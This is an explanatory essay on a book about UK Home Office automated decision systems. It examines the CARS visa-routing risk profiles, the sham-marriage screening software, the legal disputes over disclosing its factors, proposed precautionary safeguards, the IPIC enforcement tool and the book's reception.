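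The Home Office began using nationality to sort applications again on 30 October 2021, under a new ministerial authorisation. The next month it automated much of the sorting and named the system the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS). The system now used risk profiles, which are combinations of characteristics that the department associates with past abuse. In the Home Office's example, after some applicants submitted forged bank statements, a profile might pick out others like them: first-time travellers of a listed nationality who live in their home country and work for a particular employer. Applications that match a profile are classed as complex and go to a senior official.

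A nationality can get on the list because many of its citizens claim asylum in the UK, or because officers often refuse its citizens' applications for deception. The second criterion closely resembles the rule in the example of Countries A and B. The Home Office had withdrawn the Streaming Tool, but its replacement could still create a feedback loop.

Neal's inspectors examined the 42 risk profiles in use at the end of 2022. One sent applicants of four low-risk nationalities down the non-complex route. The other 41 classified applications as complex and covered 21 nationalities, always combined with another characteristic. Some were still very broad. One profile covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular place, because about 6% of such people had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The profile did not specify any check that might distinguish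 them from the other 94%. The Home Office answered that sending the application to a senior official was itself extra scrutiny.

Neal concluded that the system appeared to comply with equality law. He generally praised the equality impact assessments, in which the Home Office works out how each profile affects protected groups, although five of the ten that his inspectors sampled cited Wikipedia for statistics. Keeping the profiles up to date was a bigger problem. Of the 45 profiles Neal counts in this part of his analysis, 13 had passed their review dates, by as much as 65 weeks, and another 13 had no review date. The assessment for the whole system was about six months overdue and left out an age-based rule that the Home Office was already using.

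Some of the most troubling practices the inspectors found had nothing to do with the software. One centre required officials to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker. The policy did not call for this, and the inspectors could not establish a legal basis for it. At another point in the process, staff sent applications from certain visa centres to senior officials even when the result was "non-complex". Practices like these could lead to an experience like Pailey's without any algorithm, though nothing connects them to her application.

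A complex rating can also mean a longer wait for people who eventually get their visas. Of the applications that the Home Office received on 1 November 2022, it decided 92% of the non-complex ones within 15 working days, but only 50% of the complex ones. Both groups had paid the same standard fee.

The Home Office (2023) accepted all five of Neal's recommendations and made the system permanent. It reviewed the risk profiles, decided that the evidence justified each one, and reset the review dates.

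### The system since 2023

The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V)) (accessible)* (2023) explains to staff how the current version works in three steps. The software first checks whether the application matches a risk profile, or details such as phone numbers from earlier fraudulent applications. If it does, the application is rated complex. Otherwise, the software looks for a single strong indicator that the application is complex, such as a criminal record, or non-complex, such as a history of complying with visas. If it finds no such indicator, it counts how many of nine weaker positive attributes the applicant has. Three are enough for a non-complex rating if officials can check at least one of them against objective evidence or government records.

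The guidance tells officials not to let the rating influence their decision. Yet the rating determines who makes the decision, and junior officials cannot refuse a visa. They can only issue it or pass the application to a senior colleague. At the time of Neal's inspection, applications they passed on did not count towards their daily targets, so an official under pressure had a reason to approve a doubtful application, much as officers may have done with green files under the old tool.

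Seema Malhotra, answering for the Home Office in October 2024, told Parliament that neither the Streaming Tool nor its replacement used artificial intelligence (Malhotra 2024, *Visas*). She was correcting a common description of the old tool, which Engeda, among others, had called AI. Her statement fits what Bolt and the guidance describe, since decision trees and checklists need no machine learning. But it does not resolve the critics' concerns, because simple rules can also produce confirmation bias and feedback loops.

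The Home Office has since extended the system, which already covered some student routes, to other visas. The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution* (2025) added refugee family reunion from 2 April 2025, and the Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (family migration) (CARS(FM)) (accessible)* (2025) added marriage and family visas from 3 April. In July 2025 a minister signed an authorisation for skilled workers, and officials were considering whether to use the system for them too.

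*An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026) gives the most recent figures, from an inspection in 2025, when Bolt was again in charge. By then, visit visas alone had more than 200 risk profiles. Even so, the software rated only 21% of visit applications complex between January 2024 and June 2025, compared with 42% on the single day in November 2022 that Neal examined. The most likely reason is that the 2023 version gave applicants more ways to qualify as non-complex. The inspectors found a clear rationale and a detailed equality impact assessment for each profile they saw. The profiles remain secret, and Bolt thought this would inevitably make some people mistrust the system.

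Of the sponsored students whose applications the system rated complex between March 2024 and April 2025, 69% still received visas. Officials did no extra checks or interviews in 43% of the complex cases, so for many applicants the rating meant little more than that a more senior official decided their case.

The risk of a feedback loop remains. Since 2023 the guidance has told visa centres to check whether visa holders complied with their conditions, using a random sample of at least 10% of the people issued visas. In the example above, these checks could expose any of the 300 people from Country B with undetected forgeries who went on to break the rules. But the Home Office can't use overstaying in its risk profiles or its nationality lists, because its records of who has left the country are too unreliable. The profiles still draw mainly on asylum claims by visa holders and on refusals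 for deception, and the number of refusals depends partly on how hard officials look for deception.

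## The proposed safeguards and the book's reception

The book ends with an eleven-page chapter, "Precautionary Measures". Maxwell and Tomlinson want society to benefit from automation "without exposing individuals to unacceptable risks". Precaution is best known from environmental law. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, holds that governments should not postpone cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage just because the science is uncertain. Applied to official software, precaution would require a department to show that a system worked and that it had dealt with the foreseeable risks before running the system, rather than running it until someone showed that it did harm.

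Maxwell and Tomlinson have described parts of this programme outside the book. In their article for CHRGJ, they write that government itself should lead the work, while journalists, charities, lawyers and researchers keep up the pressure from outside. Their complaint that the Home Office deploys systems with little evidence and little thought about harm implies that it should test each system and assess its risks before deployment. Tomlinson addressed systems already in use when he gave evidence in the First-tier Tribunal case *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023). He argued that before keeping a criterion secret, a department should work out whether people could exploit that particular criterion and how likely they are to do so. He also argued that people who do not know how a system works cannot seek a remedy when it goes wrong.

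That case concerned the sham-marriage software with which the book opens.

### The sham-marriage check

Registrars must refer a proposed marriage to the Home Office if either partner is not a British or Irish national, does not have settled status, and either has only limited immigration status or cannot prove an exemption. The Upper Tribunal described the rest of the process in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024). In England and Wales, the Home Office receives the couple's details electronically, with any report of the registrar's suspicions. Software assesses the couple against eight risk factors and rates them green or red. A couple rated green can marry after the normal notice period. A couple rated red must wait longer while officials investigate, and are unlikely to get permission to marry if they fail to cooperate without a reasonable excuse. In Scotland and Northern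 Ireland, staff apply the same factors by hand.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination* (2021) dates the first automated check to March 2015 and the current version to April 2019. Unlike the visa tools, this version was developed with machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. The most powerful factors are based on the registrar's observations of the couple's behaviour. Another is the number of journeys the couple have made together, since shared flights suggest a real relationship, and a third is the difference between their ages, in days. The Home Office has refused to disclose the other five factors.

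Maxwell reports that registrars referred 16,600 couples with at least one non-European partner over a twelve-month period in 2019–20, and that officials investigated 1,299 of these couples, or about 8%. An investigation involves an interview and extensive evidence about the relationship. Officials reportedly ruled that one couple had not complied because they could not produce six months of statements for a bank account that was four months old. In another case, after a dawn raid, a man spent four months in detention before the Home Office accepted that his relationship was genuine.

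The Home Office's equality impact assessment includes a graph of results by nationality, which labels only six. Tomlinson read these approximate figures from it.

| Nationality of one partner | Share rated red | Marriages checked |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian or Greek | 20–25% | Under 500 |
| Romanian or Albanian | 20–25% | Over 1,250 |
| Pakistani | 15% | Over 1,250 |
| Indian | 10% | Over 1,250 |

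According to the assessment, the software does not use nationality, and the differences reflect who was getting married, not indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good justification. Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist who also gave evidence, answered that the Home Office had offered no such justification. He listed several possible causes of the differences. Registrars might find some couples' behaviour odd because of the couples' cultural background. Past investigators might have looked harder at certain nationalities and so found more shams among them, a pattern the software would then learn. Sham marriages might also be more common among some groups.

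Another of his explanations does not require prejudice. Suppose that 5% of marriages are shams in both a majority group of 9,000 couples and a minority group of 1,000, and that software gives a red rating to any couple whose ages differ by more than ten years. In both groups, 30% of the sham couples have such a gap. Among genuine couples, 2% in the majority have one, compared with 20% in the minority, where large age gaps are customary.

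- In the majority, the software picks out 135 sham couples and 171 genuine ones, or 3.4% of the group.
- In the minority, it picks out 15 sham couples and 190 genuine ones, or 20.5% of the group.

The two groups are equally honest, and more than nine in ten of the minority couples under investigation are genuine. The real software combines eight factors, which may reduce or increase the effect.

Tomlinson also compared the red ratings with each nationality's share of the migrant population. The comparison adds little, because a percentage of couples checked already accounts for how many couples there were. The gap between 10% and 25% needs explaining even without this comparison.

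### What precaution would have required

The Home Office deployed this system with some care. It ran a long training exercise in 2018 and 2019 to choose the factors, tried to avoid protected characteristics, and wrote an equality impact assessment. But precaution would have required it to find out how often the software wrongly flagged genuine couples of each nationality, and to justify any difference between nationalities. Past investigations alone cannot show this, because they cover only the couples officials had already chosen to investigate.

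Investigating a random sample of couples with green ratings would help. A 1% sample of those not investigated in the year cited above would be about 150 couples, who would have to undergo an intrusive process for the test. The department could also compare its results in England and Wales with those in Scotland and Northern Ireland, where people do the sorting, although the couples there may differ.

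Once the system was running, an official was supposed to review each red rating before the couple's notice period was extended. Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* describes signs that this did not always happen. The charity wrote to the Home Office in February 2023, the first step towards a judicial review. It argued that skipping the human check would break the department's own policy and leave a machine to make a decision that Parliament had given to the Home Secretary. The letter also alleged indirect discrimination by nationality and a breach of data protection law. The Home Office declined to discuss the specifics, according to the BBC's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*.

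The charity's legal director, Ariane Adam, said that couples can have their marriages delayed without learning that a machine was involved. Couples in that position can challenge only what officials did afterwards. In August 2025, the law firm Duncan Lewis reported on a client who went to court to challenge a finding that his proposed marriage was a sham. He produced a year of calls, messages and photographs, and argued that officials had ignored their own policies on interviews and assessments. The High Court allowed the case to proceed on all grounds, and the Home Office agreed to reconsider. This was a real remedy, but it came after the Home Office had detained him, and this kind of case does not test the software used to assess other couples.

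### Would disclosure help people cheat?

Outsiders learned about the eight factors through freedom of information requests. The charity Public Law Project announced its first findings in *Sham marriages and algorithmic decision making in the Home Office* (2021), which named Maxwell, then one of its research fellows, as the contact for couples who felt unfairly targeted. The charity also tried to obtain the full list of factors, but the Home Office withheld it in December 2020 and stood by that decision after an internal review in June 2021. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates freedom of information and data protection, upheld the refusal (ICO, 2022). The First-tier Tribunal agreed with the regulator in February 2023, and the Upper Tribunal found no legal error in that ruling a year later.

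The Home Office argued that couples could change their behaviour to avoid a red rating, and that criminal gangs could sell them advice on how to do it. Tomlinson replied that people cannot change some characteristics, such as nationality, so knowing about them would not help, and that changing others takes a lot of effort or coordination. He also pointed out that the Home Office had already disclosed three of the factors, at least some of which a couple could in theory manipulate. The charity added that it wanted only the list of factors, not their weights. Since the software combines all eight, a couple who changed one could not be sure it would make any difference.

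The first point is less convincing for organised crime, which was the Home Office's main worry. A couple cannot change a characteristic such as the gap between their ages, but a gang that pairs up strangers can choose two people of the same age. The point about weights is stronger. A gang would still learn something from the list, but it would have to guess how much each factor mattered, and it might pay for shared flights that changed nothing. Tomlinson was also arguing about five factors that he had not seen but the judges had, and the First-tier Tribunal was satisfied that publishing them would do real damage.

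The panel's reasons for thinking the public would gain little are less convincing. It accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination", but doubted that the list would help anyone understand it, since registrars' referrals could also be a cause. Yet Binns had explained that judging whether a difference is justified means looking at the factors and asking whether less harmful ones would work. The panel also relied on individuals' right to ask for information about automated decisions. But that right is mainly for people subject to solely automated decisions, and the panel held that the sham-marriage process was not solely automated, so couples may get little from it.

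The Home Office's conduct supports Tomlinson's idea of considering each factor separately. It released the age-difference factor because it thought the public should understand how it justified possible discrimination by age. The same reasoning would favour releasing any factor that helps explain the gap between nationalities.

### Delay and human bias

A second objection is that caution takes time, and people suffer while they wait. *Automating Immigration and Asylum* (2023), a report from Oxford, found that automated systems can speed up decisions, which benefits government agencies and some applicants. Under the EU Settlement Scheme, for example, many people with tidy tax records got their status within days. Maxwell and Tomlinson want such benefits too, and they do not call for a ban on automated systems.

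The delay that precaution would cause depends on the alternative to automation. For sham marriages, staff in Scotland and Northern Ireland already sort the couples themselves. Moving quickly can also cause delays later. An expert interviewed by Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, welcomed faster asylum decisions but warned that automated summaries could miss the nuances of an interview and so cause more delay on appeal.

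The third objection is that people are biased too. The Home Office introduced the current sham-marriage software partly to reduce the explicit discrimination that its earlier, rule-based approach made possible. If the software succeeded, holding it back for more tests would have left couples with something worse. The Public Law Project replied that nobody outside the department can tell whether the software removed the discrimination or only hid it, especially as it was trained on decisions made under the old approach. This is a good reason to compare the two methods before choosing between them, but it does not show that the old one was better. A precautionary test that examined only the software's faults would not make that comparison.

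### The present rules and the IPIC tool

Three sets of rules now cover some of the same ground as the authors' proposals.

| Rule | When it matters | What it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality duty, Equality Act 2010 | Before and during use | The department must consider the effects on protected groups | The department assesses its own system |
| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | During use | The department publishes a description of the tool | It can leave out sensitive details |
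| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | When software makes a decision | The person gets information, a chance to respond and a human review | It covers only significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |

The equality duty comes closest to precaution, and the courts have held that it requires more of public bodies when they use novel technology. The 2025 Act moves away from precaution. The earlier law allowed solely automated decisions with serious effects only in a few situations, but the Act generally allows them if the safeguards are in place, with tighter limits for decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It therefore depends more on correcting mistakes afterwards.

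Whether the Act's safeguards apply also depends on which decision a court looks at. Officials decide whether a marriage is a sham, so the safeguards would not apply to that finding. But if no one reviews a red rating, the software alone has decided to delay the wedding and start an investigation, and a couple could argue that this is a significant decision in itself.

A newer Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), raises the same problem on a larger scale. It helps enforcement staff choose which case to work on next and what action to consider. It uses rules to search the records for people who meet certain conditions and lists them in order of priority. Staff accept or reject each recommendation, and an accepted one takes effect only after they enter it in the main casework system. The Home Office told the regulator that IPIC is not trained on data, does no profiling,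 makes no automated decisions, and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. The department checks a random sample of results each year.

In its *Decision notice* (2024), the ICO accepted this account and let the Home Office withhold further details, again because people might use them to avoid enforcement. The Home Office had cited a similar case, in which it had succeeded in keeping the sham-marriage factors secret. The complaint still led the Home Office to release more of its documents during the investigation, though only after the ICO had issued a formal notice to get a response.

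Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes how the campaign group spent a year requesting information about IPIC. In August 2025 it sent the regulator a complaint of about 100 pages, which it summarised in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*. The group found that staff can filter cases by nationality and that people are not told when IPIC has processed their data. It also found that staff must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, and have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. Suppose an official gets 60 recommendations a day and doubts 12 of them. If each written reason takes five minutes, rejecting those 12 would add an hour of work that accepting them would not.

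This makes it hard to know whether the human involvement is meaningful. The Home Office sets no targets for acceptance or rejection, which helps, but a high acceptance rate could mean either that the recommendations are good or that staff have stopped checking them. Including a few recommendations known to be wrong would show which is true. The regulator's 2024 decision does not settle the matter, because it was about freedom of information, not IPIC's compliance with data protection law.

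The complaint also covers a tool for reviewing the GPS tags that some migrants on immigration bail must wear. According to Privacy International, the tool calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time before a person can exchange an ankle tag for a device that is not attached to the body. If no official can change that period, setting it is a stronger example of a solely automated decision than anything in IPIC. Privacy International wants the regulator to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools, or at least to make them comply with the law.

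Maxwell and Tomlinson's question about what should happen before a system is deployed has also been raised about asylum decisions. SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* announces a 2026 panel, hosted by the Liberal Democrat MP Paul Kohler, on the safeguards needed before AI tools become more deeply embedded.

### Endorsements, launch and later use

Most of the published praise for the book was invited. Catherine O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, wrote the foreword. The publisher also printed two endorsements. Oliver Butler of the University of Oxford called the case studies detailed and persuasive. Christiaan van Veen, who worked on digital welfare and human rights at New York University's law school, recommended the book as a primer and urged readers to heed its call for caution. The law school's human rights centre published Maxwell and Tomlinson's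 article.

The launch on 27 January 2022 was also a friendly occasion. The hosts were the Public Law Project, where both authors had worked, and the University of York, Tomlinson's employer. The panel discussed which legal and political tools had worked against risky systems and what rules government should follow in future. The speakers listed in Public Law Project's *Book launch* included Brendan McGurk, a barrister, and Divij Joshi, a researcher at University College London. In March, Tatiana Kazim of the charity published a report on the discussion of the book. Its topics included the serious flaws that even simple automation can have and the limits of reforming "racist" technologies. The second topic suggests an objection from the side opposite the Home Office, since testing and transparency can make a tool more accurate but will not satisfy someone who objects to its purpose.

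Tomlinson presented the book again that month at an online event advertised in the Edinburgh Centre for International and Global Law's *Book event*. No academic journal appears to have reviewed it. Tomlinson cited the book in his evidence on the sham-marriage software as an account of the growing research on automated immigration systems. Later researchers have studied closely related subjects. Schwarzmann (2024), in *The Computer Says So*, compared immigration tools in Canada, the United States and the UK, and Narita (2024) wrote a thesis on the Home Office's digital systems and the private companies behind them. Both thank Tomlinson, but that is not evidence that the book influenced them.
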